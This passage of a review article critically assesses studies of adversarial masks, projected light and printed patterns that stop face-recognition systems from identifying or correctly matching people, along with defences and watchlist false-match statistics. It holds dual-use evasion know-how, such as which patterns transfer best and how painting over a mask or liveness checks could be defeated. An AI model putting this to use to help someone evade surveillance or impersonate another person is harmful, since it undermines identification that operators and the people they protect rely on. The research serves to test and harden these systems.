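The researchers also computed a personal mask for each person tested, to see how much better it would work than the universal one. The personal masks lowered the similarity by only about 0.1 more. This small gap suggests that the universal mask exploits something general in how the network represents faces.

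The finished pattern looks rather like the lower half of a face, so Zolfi and colleagues checked whether any mask with a face on it might confuse the software. They tested masks showing the lower half of an ordinary male or female face, which reduced the similarity to about 0.45. Together with the blue mask's 0.547 from the smaller test, this gives a rough breakdown: covering the face lowered the similarity by about 0.14, putting a stranger's mouth and chin on the mask lowered it by another 0.1, and the calculated pattern lowered it by the remaining 0.35, more than half of the total effect in this test.

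Zolfi and colleagues also tested defences. The system recognised people in only 0.4% of about 10,000 pictures with the patterned mask added digitally. When software painted a blue mask over the patterned one before recognition, the rate rose to 65.5%. This defence works because it removes the pattern, but the operator needs software that can detect and correctly locate the patterned mask.

The sex of the people in the training photographs hardly mattered. A pattern calculated only on men lowered the similarity for women to 0.097, and one calculated only on women lowered it for men to 0.145. Even the pattern calculated on women looked like a man's face. Zolfi and colleagues suggest this may point to a hidden bias in the networks, but they didn't test this.

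### Transfer to other networks

All those results are white-box. To test transfer, Zolfi and colleagues applied the pattern from the 100-layer network to ArcFace networks of other depths. The mean similarity was 0.168 with 50 layers, 0.182 with 34 and 0.282 with 18, so the effect was weaker on networks less like the original. A mask computed on all the depths together did best over the whole group, though on any one network it was no better than a mask made for that network.

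Networks also differ in their training rule. A pattern calculated on a network trained with the MagFace rule lowered the similarity to 0.065 on that network, but only to 0.2 on one trained with CosFace and 0.255 on one trained with ArcFace. Its colours were quite different from those of the patterns calculated on the other two. Changing the photographs made less difference. The pattern from CASIA-WebFace lowered the similarity to 0.128 on CelebA and 0.114 on MS-Celeb, two other public collections, with 200 people from each.

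These are low figures, but all nine networks in the study belong to the ResNet family of designs. *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) retested the method on a more varied group that included two compact designs, MobileNet and GhostNet. It tested universal patterns for impersonation instead of dodging. A pattern succeeded with 98.6% of the test pictures on the network used to calculate it. The average success rate on networks of other designs was between 41.2% and 76.3%, depending on which network was used to calculate the pattern. Random patterns never succeeded more than 1.1% of the time.

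The pattern transfers to less closely related networks, but it is much less effective on them. Even these figures may overstate how well it transfers, since Gong and colleagues ran the transfer tests with only one target, the easiest to impersonate of the four they had tried. Their results also differ from those of Zolfi and colleagues on which training rule makes the best substitute. Patterns from the ArcFace network transferred worst, at 43.2%, while those from the MagFace network reached 68.2%. The studies' different goals may explain this, but an attacker choosing a substitute gets little guidance from them.

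There is less evidence for commercial software. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *From Pixels to Reality* that patches made with the Zolfi method gave a similarity of 0.30 on MobileFaceNet, a published network, but 0.784 on the commercial service Face++. None of the five methods they compared got below 0.755 on Face++.

An attacker can also compute a pattern without access to a network's internals, as long as the network returns similarity scores. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, built a universal grey pattern for the forehead by adding random soft blobs and keeping whichever lowered the score most. After about 10,000 queries to an ArcFace network, the pattern pushed 80.7% of digital test pairs below the match threshold, compared with 2.3% for a plain grey rectangle.

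The success rate was even higher, at 86.4%, on FaceNet, a network not used in the search. But Kaznacheev and colleagues also pasted a stranger's forehead onto the faces, and that alone defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of cases, compared with 5.7% for ArcFace. Most of the apparent transfer could therefore come from FaceNet's weakness against any foreign skin and texture. The Zolfi study used printed male and female faces as a similar control, and transfer results are hard to interpret without one.

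### A mask made of 128 coloured blocks

The Zolfi pattern has 6,720 separately adjustable pixels, which may be more detail than coarse cloth can hold. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing how well face recognition withstands attack, uses a much coarser grid of 16 × 8 colours. Its software enlarges the grid, splits it down the middle and bends each half to fit one side of the face. This flat approximation does not reconstruct the face in three dimensions, and the published procedure does not randomly vary light or position.

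Tong and colleagues varied what the attacker knows. They tested five systems on one photograph each of a hundred people. For each photograph, the system had to choose among those hundred people. The table gives the share of photographs that a system assigned to the wrong person when each photograph had its own mask pattern.

| System attacked | Nothing known | Training photographs known | Network design known | Both known |
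|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 26% | 32% | 63% | 100% |
| FaceNet | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 18 layers | 27% | 33% | 71% | 100% |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 29% | 36% | 67% | 99% |
| ArcFace, 101 layers | 26% | 36% | 54% | 99% |

Knowing the network's design helped attackers far more than knowing its training photographs. This fits the Zolfi results, where transfer worked best between networks of similar depth. When the attacker knew neither, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to less than a third. Impersonation masks made without any knowledge of the system did even worse, succeeding in at most 1% of attempts, according to the appendix of *FACESEC* (2021).

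Systems that compare embeddings, as CCTV systems do, were easier to dodge. Without knowledge of the target, the masks succeeded on 67% of photographs against VGGFace and 62% against FaceNet. Tong and colleagues set the threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, compared with 1% in the corridor test, and a stricter threshold makes dodging easier. Their tables also don't include a plain mask for comparison.

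They also calculated shared patterns, but with a different formula. The Zolfi formula lowers the average similarity, which can look good while a few people remain easy to recognise. To prevent that, theirs concentrates on whichever face in the group is currently hardest to disguise. One mask shared by 20 faces still defeated the systems that choose among a hundred people 56% to 91% of the time, and those that compare embeddings 92% to 100% of the time.

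These figures are less impressive than they look because Tong and colleagues calculated each mask from a group of 20 photographs and then tested it on the same 20. This shows that one mask can disguise 20 known photographs at once, but not that it would work for a new person or even for another photograph of someone in the group. Zolfi and colleagues, by contrast, tested their pattern on 200 new people.

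Tong and colleagues call these attacks "physically realizable", meaning that somebody could print the patterns, but all of the tests were digital. They argue that editing images is much faster than making objects and photographing them, and that a system that resists the digital version should also resist the printed one, because a digital attacker has fewer constraints. By the same reasoning, a digital success rate is a rough upper limit on the physical rate, not an estimate of it. The limit is only rough because a real mask can cause misses that the digital one doesn't, for example by disrupting the camera's exposure.

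### A pattern that also fools mask detectors

An operator could respond to patterned masks by first checking for a mask and then comparing only the eye region, as in the system Ngan and colleagues outlined. In *Masked Faces with Faced Masks*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2022) designed an attack on both the face recognition model and a mask detector at once.

Their mask shows the lower half of a computer-generated face. The software picks the face most similar to the wearer's from 3,136 such faces, cuts out the part below the eyes and stretches it, triangle by triangle, to fit the photograph. It then adds a faint computed pattern and smooths the result by replacing each pixel with a weighted mix of its neighbours. The calculation pushes the new embedding away from the original and lowers the detector's estimate of how likely the person is to be wearing a mask. The software computes a new pattern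 for every photograph, so the pattern is neither universal nor personal in the usual sense.

Zhu and colleagues tested 3,530 pictures of 80 celebrities against a gallery of a million images. The table gives the share of searches that ranked the right person first and the share of masks that the detector found.

| Mask | Right person ranked first | Mask detected |
|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | 73.89% | 90.53% |
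| Printed face, no computed pattern | 51.46% | 27.74% |
| Printed face with computed pattern | 0.001% | 6.95% |

Masks printed with a face got past the detector in nearly three quarters of cases, probably because it was trained on pictures of plain masks. About half the recognition searches still succeeded with these masks, and fewer did once the computed pattern was added. On two networks that were not used to compute the pattern, the right person came first in 6.74% and 5.46% of searches, so this pattern also lost some of its strength when transferred to other networks.

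Pandemic restrictions prevented Zhu and colleagues from recruiting people to wear the masks, so they printed 20 of the altered faces on an office printer and photographed the prints. They shrank the photographs to 112 × 112 pixels, cut out the mask area and pasted it back onto the original digital pictures. The network used to compute the pattern still never ranked the right person first. The other two networks did so in 16.92% and 16.33% of cases, well over twice the digital figures. The much smaller set of faces could explain part of the increase, but printing also visibly shifted the colours, which would be expected to weaken the pattern.

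This test checks whether the pattern survives a printer's colours and being photographed again. It is weaker evidence than a test with a worn mask because nearly everything else stayed fixed. The paper didn't bend round a nose or slip down it. The mask was pasted back onto the same photograph, and in the exact position, for which the software had calculated it, and the eyes and forehead around it were never printed. No head turned, no shadow fell across the pattern, and nobody moved towards the camera.

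Pasting also skips detecting and aligning a face in a worn mask. Errors in those steps could help the wearer by disrupting the match, or weaken the pattern by moving it away from the position it was designed for. Tests that paste re-photographed prints onto prepared portraits can't show which effect is larger.

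## The corridor test with thirty people

In the corridor test, Zolfi and colleagues tried their pattern on real masks instead of pasting it onto pictures of faces. Thirty people walked along a corridor in front of a network camera while software automatically found, aligned and compared their faces. The system identified one of the thirty when they wore the fabric version of the mask, and at least 25 when they wore each of the comparison masks.

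### One camera and seven walks

A Dahua IPC-HDBW1431E camera filmed a long corridor. The MTCNN face detector found and aligned the face in each frame, and the 100-layer ArcFace network turned it into an embedding. Zolfi and colleagues had used that same network to calculate the pattern, so the live test was a white-box attack.

Fifteen men and fifteen women took part, with the approval of the university's ethics committee. Each person made seven walks: one with a bare face, one in an ordinary blue disposable mask, one in a mask of randomly coloured pixels, two in masks showing the lower half of a man's or a woman's face, and two with the calculated pattern, printed once on a white fabric mask and once on ordinary paper cut to the shape of a mask.

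Because each person was tested in all seven conditions, someone whom the software finds hard to recognise lowers all seven results instead of distorting one. This makes the comparison between masks much fairer than using a separate group for each. But one walk per person in each mask provides little data. If a man happened to look at the floor while wearing the fabric mask, any resulting drop in recognition would be wrongly attributed to the mask's pattern. The study also doesn't report the order in which people wore the masks or whether the light changed between walks.

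The stored embeddings came from two photographs of each participant and a copy of each photograph with an ordinary mask drawn on it. In the digital tests, adding masked copies had raised the similarity to faces in plain masks. With a watchlist of only bare-faced photographs, the blue mask would therefore probably have hidden more people, and the calculated pattern would have had a smaller advantage.

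Zolfi and colleagues set the similarity threshold using pictures of 1,000 people from CASIA-WebFace, with masks drawn on them. They chose 0.38, the value at which the system wrongly accepted 1% of comparisons. They used a 1% rate because they regard CCTV as a "semi-critical" use of face recognition. To reduce false alarms further, they had the system name a person only after 7 matches within 10 frames.

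### Recognition rates for each mask

The table gives the recognition rate for each walk, averaged over the participants.

| Worn on the face | What it adds | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 74.83% |
| Random colours | Covers the lower face with a busy print | 54.76% |
| Blue disposable mask | Covers the lower face | 53.04% |
| Printed male face | Adds a stranger's mouth and chin | 30.85% |
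| Printed female face | Adds a stranger's mouth and chin | 28.36% |
| Calculated pattern on fabric | Adds the optimised colours | 5.72% |
| Calculated pattern on paper | Adds the optimised colours | 4.61% |

The system missed a quarter of the frames even when people's faces were uncovered, which shows how poor corridor pictures can be. Masks in random colours hindered it no more than plain blue ones, so a bright, busy print alone doesn't defeat this network.

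The recognition rate falls in three steps of similar size. Covering the face lowers it by about 22 percentage points, a stranger's printed face by another 22 to 25, and the calculated pattern by a further 23 to 25. The calculation therefore accounts for about a third of the total fall, compared with more than half of the fall in similarity in the digital tests. The two measures needn't agree, because the recognition rate depends only on whether a frame's similarity falls below 0.38, while the average similarity also depends on how far below it falls.

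A stranger's printed face removed nearly half of the matched frames that remained with a blue mask, but none of the comparison masks hid more than 5 of the 30 wearers. The fabric mask with the calculated pattern hid 29. The system therefore identified at least 24 people in the printed female face whom it failed to identify in the fabric mask, and chance is not a plausible explanation for such a large difference.

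The exact rate is less certain. At the 95% confidence level, one identification in thirty is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 17%, and 25 in thirty with a rate between 65% and 94%. These ranges are far apart, so the pattern clearly worked in this corridor. But the abstract's figure of 3.34% for the fabric mask is based on one identified person, and a second identification would have doubled it.

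Paper did slightly better than fabric, which Zolfi and colleagues attribute to the printer's limited ability to reproduce the colours on cloth. The survey by Guesmi and colleagues swaps the two figures, giving 5.72% for paper and 4.61% for fabric. The original order is more credible because it comes from the study itself and fits the explanation about the colours. The difference is only about one percentage point and is based on single walks by thirty people, so it is weak evidence about which material is better in general.

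### Why frame rates don't predict how many people the system identifies

The simplest way to get from frames to people is to treat each frame as an independent toss of a weighted coin. If *p* is the chance of a match in one frame, the chance of at least seven matches in ten frames is

$$P(X \ge 7) = \sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, p^{k}\,(1-p)^{10-k}$$

The term in tall brackets is the number of ways to place *k* matches among ten frames. For the blue mask, *p* is 0.5304, so the chance of exactly seven matches is 14.7%, of eight 6.2%, of nine 1.6% and of ten 0.2%. The chance of at least seven matches is therefore about 23%. For the fabric mask, *p* is 0.0572, and the chance of at least seven matches is about one in five million.

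The system gets many chances to identify a person during one walk. Suppose the camera captures 100 usable frames, or ten separate windows of ten. If each window has a 23% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.77¹⁰, or roughly 93%. Overlapping windows raise it further. For the blue mask, this simple model agrees well with the 25 or more people the system identified.

The model fails badly for the printed female face. At 28.36% per frame, a window reaches seven matches less than 1% of the time. Across all 91 overlapping windows in a walk of 100 frames, the chance of an identification is still below one in three, but the system identified at least 25 of 30 people. The study gives no frame counts, but each walk would have needed more than 500 usable frames for the model to produce that result. The model is also wrong about the fabric mask. With 100 frames per walk,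 the chance under the model that the system would identify any of the thirty wearers is less than one in two thousand, but it identified one.

One false assumption is that frames are independent. At ordinary frame rates, consecutive frames show nearly the same face at the same angle in the same light, so the result tends to be the same from one frame to the next. If a woman is recognisable only while she passes under a lamp, all her matches fall in that stretch. A modest share of recognised frames can then easily include seven close together. This clustering is the more likely explanation for the result with the printed female face, because the matches had to be spread over at least 25 people.

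The model also gives every wearer the same chance of a match. Suppose the system recognises one person in the fabric mask in 80% of frames and the other 29 in 3.2%. The average would still be 5.7%, but the first person would have an 88% chance of reaching seven matches in any given window, while the others would have almost none. A mask that fits one person badly, or a face that is unusually distinctive to the network, could produce this pattern. Zolfi and colleagues don't publish rates for individual participants, so readers can't check whether this happened.

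A smaller problem is that the recognition rate leaves out frames in which the detector found no face, while the 7-in-10 rule, as worded in the study, counts all frames. If the detector finds a face in only 80% of frames, the chance of a match in a blue mask drops from 53% to 42% per frame, and the chance of at least seven matches in ten frames drops from 23% to about 8%. To judge whether a mask hides people, a reader needs the count of people identified, which no calculation from the recognition rate can replace.

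### From 0.4% on the screen to 5.72% in the corridor

With the pattern added digitally, the system had recognised people in 0.4% of pictures. In the corridor the figure was 5.72%, about fourteen times as high. Physical attacks are expected to be less effective than digital ones, and that surely explains part of the difference. The printer shifted the colours, the cloth sat differently on each face, and the wearers moved. In the digital test, the same software drew the mask as when the pattern was calculated, so the conditions were almost those the pattern was made for.

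The two figures also come from different samples. The digital evaluation used about 10,000 photographs of 100 people from CASIA-WebFace, while the corridor test used video frames of thirty other people at one site. The stored embeddings combined five photographs and five masked copies in the digital evaluation, but only two of each in the corridor test.

With only thirty people, one person can change the average considerably. Someone recognised in every frame would alone add 3.3 percentage points. If the one person identified in the fabric mask was recognised in 80% of frames, she would account for almost half of the 5.72% average, and the rate for everybody else would be about 3%. The fourteenfold difference between the digital and physical tests is therefore not a reliable general conversion factor.

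The pattern lost strength in the corridor even though the faces there seem to have been, if anything, harder to match. When software hid the pattern under a drawn blue mask, the system recognised 65.5% of the digital pictures and 57.3% of the corridor frames. This suggests that printing and wearing the masks caused part of the loss.

### Painting over the mask

Zolfi and colleagues had already tried the drawn blue mask as a defence in their digital tests. On the faces cropped from the corridor videos, it raised the recognition rate from 5.72% to 57.3%.

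This is slightly above the 53.04% for people who really wore blue masks, so replacement removed essentially all of the pattern's effect. It can't improve recognition much further because the mouth and chin stay hidden. Zolfi and colleagues don't report how many people the defended system identified. Since the system had identified at least 25 of 30 people in real blue masks at a lower recognition rate, it would probably have identified most of the wearers with the defence in place.

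Zolfi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew of the defence and responded to it. Changing the colours within the mask wouldn't work as long as the software covers the whole mask. The attacker would have to stop the software from detecting the mask or placing the replacement correctly, or use some part of the face that the replacement leaves exposed.

Digital evidence suggests that the first and last of these are possible. The printed faces of Zhu and colleagues mostly escaped a mask detector, and the pattern of Kaznacheev and colleagues sits on the forehead, which a drawn mask would not cover. None of these studies combined either method with a worn mask in front of a camera that used replacement. Ngan and colleagues suspected that patterned masks might make software mislocate facial features, which could misplace the replacement. The 57.3% suggests that this was not a serious problem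 in the corridor, but the pattern there was designed only against the recognition network, so there was no reason to expect it to cause such errors.

An operator could draw a blue mask on every face, masked or not, so that fooling the mask detector would make no difference. This would also hide the lower half of bare faces, so their recognition rate would fall from about 75% towards the 53% for the blue mask. Comparing each face both with and without the drawn mask would avoid that loss, but it would give every stranger two chances of a false match.

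Zolfi and colleagues also suggest adding patterned masks to the network's training pictures, but they report no results for this. In *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021), Deng, Guo and colleagues tested the approach with plain masks, using 100-layer ArcFace networks and pictures of 6,964 people, each with one masked and two unmasked photographs. When a tenth of the training pictures had a mask drawn on them, the share of masked photographs matched correctly rose from 69.1% to 77.3% with one set of training data, and from 75.6% to 83.7% with a larger one. Accuracy on unmasked faces fell by about half a percentage point. A network trained this way should also rely less on the area an adversarial pattern covers, but an attacker with access to the network could calculate a new pattern, and Deng, Guo and colleagues did not test this.

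### A known network in one corridor

Outside a laboratory, an attacker rarely has access to the system's own network when designing a mask. Zolfi and colleagues therefore also ran the faces cropped from the corridor videos through other networks, and report that the masks had a similar effect. This is better evidence that the attack transfers to other networks than a purely digital test would be, because the masks' colours had already passed through the printer, the fabric and the camera.

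The test is still limited, because the other networks received faces that MTCNN had already found and aligned. A different product would use its own detector, which might align a masked face differently. The networks were also similar, all using the ResNet design. Commercial software may be less susceptible. When Leonenkova and colleagues used a phone screen to show a commercial camera patches made with the same method, the patches succeeded in 28% of trials.

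Thirty participants is a large sample for this field, where many physical tests have used fewer than ten. But all thirty walked through the same corridor in front of the same camera. Zolfi and colleagues say only that the corridor was long. They give no light levels or distances, and they average the results over the whole walk.

Recognition may have varied widely around that average. If a quarter of the frames showed the wearer close to the camera and the system recognised nobody in the rest, an overall rate of 5.72% would mean almost 23% at close range. A camera beside a door, where everyone comes close, might then do far better than the corridor result suggests. It could also do worse, if the few matches came from a stretch with unusually good light. The test can't distinguish these cases, and anyone planning a camera system or relying on a mask would need to know which is true.

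The study also doesn't report results by sex, though it had equal numbers of men and women, and it doesn't give the participants' ages or skin colours. The Department of Homeland Security's trials found that plain masks caused more errors for Black volunteers, so it is hard to apply the study's average to other people without knowing more about who was tested.

Zolfi and colleagues argue that the mask would arouse no suspicion because so many people wore masks during the pandemic, but they didn't ask any observers. The pattern looks like the lower half of a face in odd colours, and far fewer people wear masks today, so a guard might notice a wearer whom the network fails to recognise.

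### Why a 1% false acceptance rate fails on a large watchlist

The threshold of 0.38 applies to a small system. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *f* and the list has *N* people, a stranger sets off at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>. As long as this probability is small, it is close to *f* × *N*, so doubling the list roughly doubles the number of false matches. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) derives the same rule for watchlist searches, but also reports a tested algorithm that does not follow it.

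The table shows what a rate of 1% means for lists of different lengths. The last column gives the rate that would limit false matches to one stranger in 10,000.

| People on the list | False matches per stranger at 1% | Chance of at least one | Rate needed for one stranger in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 26% | 1 in 300,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 1 in 10 million |
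| 18,000 | 180 | Practically certain | 1 in 180 million |

The last row uses a realistic watchlist size. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each use of live face recognition in London that year, with watchlists mostly between 17,000 and 19,000 people. On 23 July, near Oxford Circus, the cameras captured an estimated 50,465 faces and the watchlist had 18,100 names, which makes 913 million possible pairs of a face and a name. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, about nine million of those pairs would have been false matches. The police recorded twelve alerts that day, none of them false.

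The pattern is the same over a longer period. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports a false alert rate of 0.0003% among more than three million scanned faces, or about ten false alerts. The police system's threshold of 0.64 can't be compared with 0.38 because its software uses a different scale, but the false match rates can be compared. With about 18,000 names on the list, 0.0003% of faces comes to about one false match in six billion comparisons, roughly 60 million times lower than the corridor system's 1%.

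The rule of 7 in 10 would remove some of the false matches. If frames were independent, it would remove nearly all of them, since seven false matches to the same person, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, would be extremely unlikely. But a stranger who resembles somebody on the list in one frame will probably resemble the same person in the next. This correlation between frames helped the system identify people wearing the printed female face, and it would also make the system more likely to misidentify strangers. Measuring how much protection the rule gives would require a count of false identifications on real video, which Zolfi and colleagues don't report.

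The 1% rate can also vary at the same threshold. Zolfi and colleagues measured it on web photographs with drawn masks, and bare-faced people in a dim corridor could have a different rate. A stranger's risk of a false match also depends on which groups are on the list. NIST calculates this risk as a sum over those groups, because false matches are more common between some groups than others. Two lists of equal length can give the same person different risks.

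An operator with a long list has to raise the threshold, which increases misses for everyone. Suppose the similarity scores for bare faces and for each mask follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the operator raises the threshold by that amount. The recognition rate would fall from 75% to 37% for bare faces, from 53% to 18% for blue masks, from 28% to 6% for the printed female face, and from 5.7% to 0.5% for the calculated pattern on fabric. The real curves will differ, but a higher threshold can't increase any of these rates, because every frame that failed at 0.38 would still fail.

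The calculated pattern would then hide its wearers even better, but its advantage over the comparison masks would shrink because the system would identify fewer people in those too. In this example, its advantage over the blue mask falls from 47 percentage points to 17. The contrast between 1 and at least 25 out of 30 people identified therefore depends partly on a threshold that a large watchlist could not use.

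At a stricter setting, a network of this type can miss many people wearing real masks. In the masked-face challenge, Deng and colleagues set the false acceptance rate at one in 10,000, a hundred times stricter than in the corridor. The two 100-layer ArcFace networks without special training then missed 31% and 24% of the masked photographs. On a different, mostly unmasked collection, the same networks missed only about 3%. Making the rate another ten times stricter raised the misses there from 3.2% to 4.7% for one network and from 2.7% to 4.1% for the other.

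Even a false match rate of one in 10,000 would be far too high for London, where comparing a stranger with a watchlist of 18,000 people would cause 1.8 false matches on average. A watchlist that size needs better software as well as a higher threshold. NIST's 2023 results show that better software exists, at least for travellers who face a camera at a border desk.

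## The mask method retested on a commercial camera

Zolfi and colleagues chose the network for their corridor test and had full access to it. In 2026 a group at Lomonosov Moscow State University tried the same method on a commercial face recognition camera whose software they could not inspect. The mask patterns stopped the camera from recognising the right person in 28% of trials.

### Five volunteers and a phone screen

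Leonenkova and colleagues tested three women and two men, who acted as authorised users whom the camera could already recognise. Each volunteer held a phone near the mouth with a pattern on its screen, and the camera reported whom it recognised. A trial counted as a successful attack if the camera reported anything other than the correct name.

The group compared the Zolfi method with two other earlier methods, Sibling Attack and FaceOff, and with two variants of their own. For each volunteer, they calculated five personal patterns with each method and tried each pattern five times, for a total of 125 trials per method. They also used the online service Face++ and MobileFaceNet, a published network, to measure the similarity between altered and unaltered pictures, where a lower similarity should mean a better disguise.

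| Method | Success on the camera | Similarity on Face++ | Similarity on MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method with smoothness penalty | 56% | 0.755 | 0.15 |
| New method without it | 48% | 0.777 | 0.17 |
| Zolfi method | 28% | 0.784 | 0.30 |
| FaceOff | 24% | 0.787 | 0.26 |
| Sibling Attack | 24% | 0.804 | 0.20 |

The methods rank in the same order on Face++ as on the camera, but not on MobileFaceNet, where the Zolfi patterns came last instead of third. This difference matters little because the three earlier methods had almost the same results on the camera. The two new variants did best on all three systems.

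But the similarity scores are a poor guide to how often a pattern will work. In *RSTAM*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set a match threshold of 0.302 for MobileFace, which is apparently the same design as MobileFaceNet. All five averages on MobileFaceNet are below that threshold and would count as non-matches, yet the camera still recognised people in about three quarters of the trials with the earlier methods.

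Leonenkova and colleagues expected the smoothness penalty to matter less on a screen because screens reproduce abrupt colour changes better than printers do. They argue that dropping the penalty helps a pattern transfer to other systems. Their own results are weak evidence for the opposite, since the variant with the penalty did better on the camera and on both networks.

They also note that the camera still recognised the person when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern, so most of the 28% probably comes from the calculated pattern. But they don't say how many trials they ran for these controls, so a small effect of the phone itself could have gone unnoticed. The camera also still detected a face, with an average confidence of 56.3 for the Zolfi patterns and 62.6 for the variant that did best on this measure. They give no figure for a bare face for comparison.

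### How far to trust the 28%

If the 125 trials were independent, which they probably weren't, a result of 28% would be compatible with a true rate between about 21% and 36%, at the 95% confidence level. With 125 trials, a success rate can be any multiple of 0.8%, yet all five rates in the table are multiples of 4%. That would happen by chance about once in 3,000 times.

More likely, the group gave each pattern a single score for its five trials, or all five trials of a pattern tended to turn out the same way. The 28% would then rest on 7 successful patterns out of 25, and the range would widen to between 14% and 48%. The new method's advantage would also be less certain, because two equally good methods would still show a gap as large as 14 of 25 against 7 of 25 by chance about one time in twelve.

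Even this wider range assumes that results for five patterns on the same face are independent, and only five people were tested. If the Zolfi patterns hid one volunteer in all 25 trials and the other four in 10 of their 100 trials, the total would be 35 of 125, or exactly 28%. Leonenkova and colleagues publish no results for individual volunteers, so the method may have worked very well for one person and rarely for the rest.

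### Why 28% can't be set against 29 of 30

In the corridor, the fabric mask hid 29 of 30 wearers. Its success rate fell to 28% on the commercial camera, but the unknown software may not explain the whole drop, because nearly everything else about the test changed as well.

The corridor figure counts people under the 7-in-10 rule, while the Moscow figure counts single trials. If each trial were one independent frame, the camera would match a person in 72% of frames. Under the corridor's rule, it would then reach seven matches in about 70% of ten-frame windows, and it would identify the person in at least one of three separate windows 97% of the time. A pattern that succeeds in 28% of single frames might therefore hide almost nobody walking down a corridor. The corridor figure most comparable to the Moscow one is the share of frames in which the system failed to recognise wearers of the fabric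 mask, which was 94%.

The Moscow test also used a phone screen instead of a printed mask. A phone is flat and leaves visible part of the face that a mask would cover, which should favour the mask. But a screen avoids a printer's colour errors, and the Moscow patterns were tailored to individuals, which had given a slight advantage in the digital tests by Zolfi and colleagues.

The camera's threshold is unknown. A camera that controls entry may well use a stricter threshold than the one in the corridor, which was set for a false acceptance rate of 1%, and that would make the camera easier to dodge. The volunteers cooperated by standing in front of the camera, which gave the software a better view of the face but also a sharper view of the pattern. Leonenkova and colleagues don't give the distance, the lighting or the name of the camera, although they did report their findings to its manufacturer.

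Some of these differences make the attack easier and others make it harder, but nobody has measured by how much. The 28% is therefore not an estimate of how well a Zolfi mask would work on a commercial CCTV system. It does show that patterns calculated on published networks can have some effect on a closed product, and that an attack that almost always succeeds on a known network may not succeed as often on other systems.

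### Known and closed systems under the same conditions

A fairer way to measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the software is to test it on known and unknown systems in one experiment. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020), a study from Visa Research, came close to this. The researchers projected calculated patterns of light onto volunteers' faces in a room with fixed lighting. A web camera filmed each person for about 30 seconds while they moved their head naturally. The researchers targeted two published networks, FaceNet and SphereFace, and one commercial system, which they attacked with patterns calculated on FaceNet.

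All ten volunteers dodged both FaceNet and SphereFace, but only seven dodged the commercial system. When 25 people tried to pass for the actor Rowan Atkinson, 23 succeeded on FaceNet, 21 on SphereFace and 15 on the commercial system. The carrier, the room and the false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 stayed the same, so most of the drop probably comes from the closed software. But ten people is a small sample, and the true dodging rate on the commercial system could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 93%.

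The scoring also favored the attacker, since a single matching picture in the 30 seconds counted as a successful impersonation. Nguyen and colleagues don't say whether a dodge required every picture to fail or just one, a difference that is decisive for surveillance. They also report no test with plain light, which alone might have hidden some faces. Because the attacker has to line up the projector with the face and the camera beforehand, the method hardly suits someone walking past CCTV.

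A system that the attacker has never seen isn't always harder to fool. Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people walking towards a camera wearing their printed forehead pattern. ArcFace, the network they had used to make the pattern, misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the light and the set of comparison faces. FaceNet, which they had not used, misidentified them in 92% to 99%. The physical test didn't include a plain patch for comparison, and in their earlier digital tests a stranger's forehead had easily confused FaceNet. They didn't test a commercial system.

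The Zolfi method has had one more physical retest, this time with worn masks. Gong and colleagues printed patterns on paper, filmed five women and five men wearing them, and took ten frames from each short video. They wanted an ArcFace network they had access to to accept each wearer as a chosen other person. It did so in 76.75% of frames, compared with 3% for surgical masks and 7.25% for masks with fashionable prints. The method therefore works on real faces when another group uses it, at least if the attacker has access to the network.

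Gong and colleagues tested commercial services only with edited pictures, not with printed masks captured by a camera. The Zolfi patterns raised the similarity to the target by 22 points on Baidu, 24 on Tencent and 38 on iFLYTEK. These are large shifts, but they can't be converted into success rates without each service's threshold.

### Phones and door systems

Most other work on commercial products concerns impersonation. In their survey, Wang and colleagues rate it the greater threat and mention tests on face unlock on phones and the payment app Alipay.

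Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough of these tests, reported in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. They 3D-printed solid, coloured pieces and stuck them over the eyes and nose of volunteers, each of whom tried to pass for another person. The targets included two phones and two access control systems. All four had depth cameras and software that checks for fake faces, and the access control systems also had infrared cameras.

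The table sets their results beside the other physical tests on commercial products. The rates for dodging can't be compared with those for impersonation.

| Test | Pattern | Goal | Success on commercial products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonenkova and colleagues, Zolfi method | Phone screen near the mouth | Dodging | 28% of trials |
| Leonenkova and colleagues, best variant | Phone screen near the mouth | Dodging | 56% of trials |
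| Nguyen and colleagues | Projected light | Dodging | 7 of 10 attempts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Projected light | Impersonation | 15 of 25 attempts |
| Yang and colleagues | Solid piece over eyes and nose | Impersonation | 23 of 50, 6 of 10, 7 of 10 and 3 of 10 pairs on four devices |

Results differed a good deal across the four devices, but three of the samples are too small to rank them. On the device tested with 50 pairs, 33 attackers scored above the recognition threshold. The check for fake faces stopped 10 of them, and the other 23 got through. Four commercial services for detecting fake faces did worse, accepting between 41 and 48 of the 50 attackers as real people. A CCTV operator could not count on such services to catch a shaped, face-like disguise. A flat cloth mask may be easier to detect, since Yang and colleagues argue that depth and infrared cameras easily reveal flat patterns.

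In their digital tests, success also depended on which part of the face was covered. On one commercial recognition service, solid pieces over the eyes and nose succeeded in 87% of impersonation attempts, while pieces covering the area of a respirator succeeded in 50%. For flat patterns, the figures were 36% and 9%. Altering only the area under a mask therefore seems a poor way to impersonate someone on that service. This may not hold for dodging, where even a plain mask helps the wearer.

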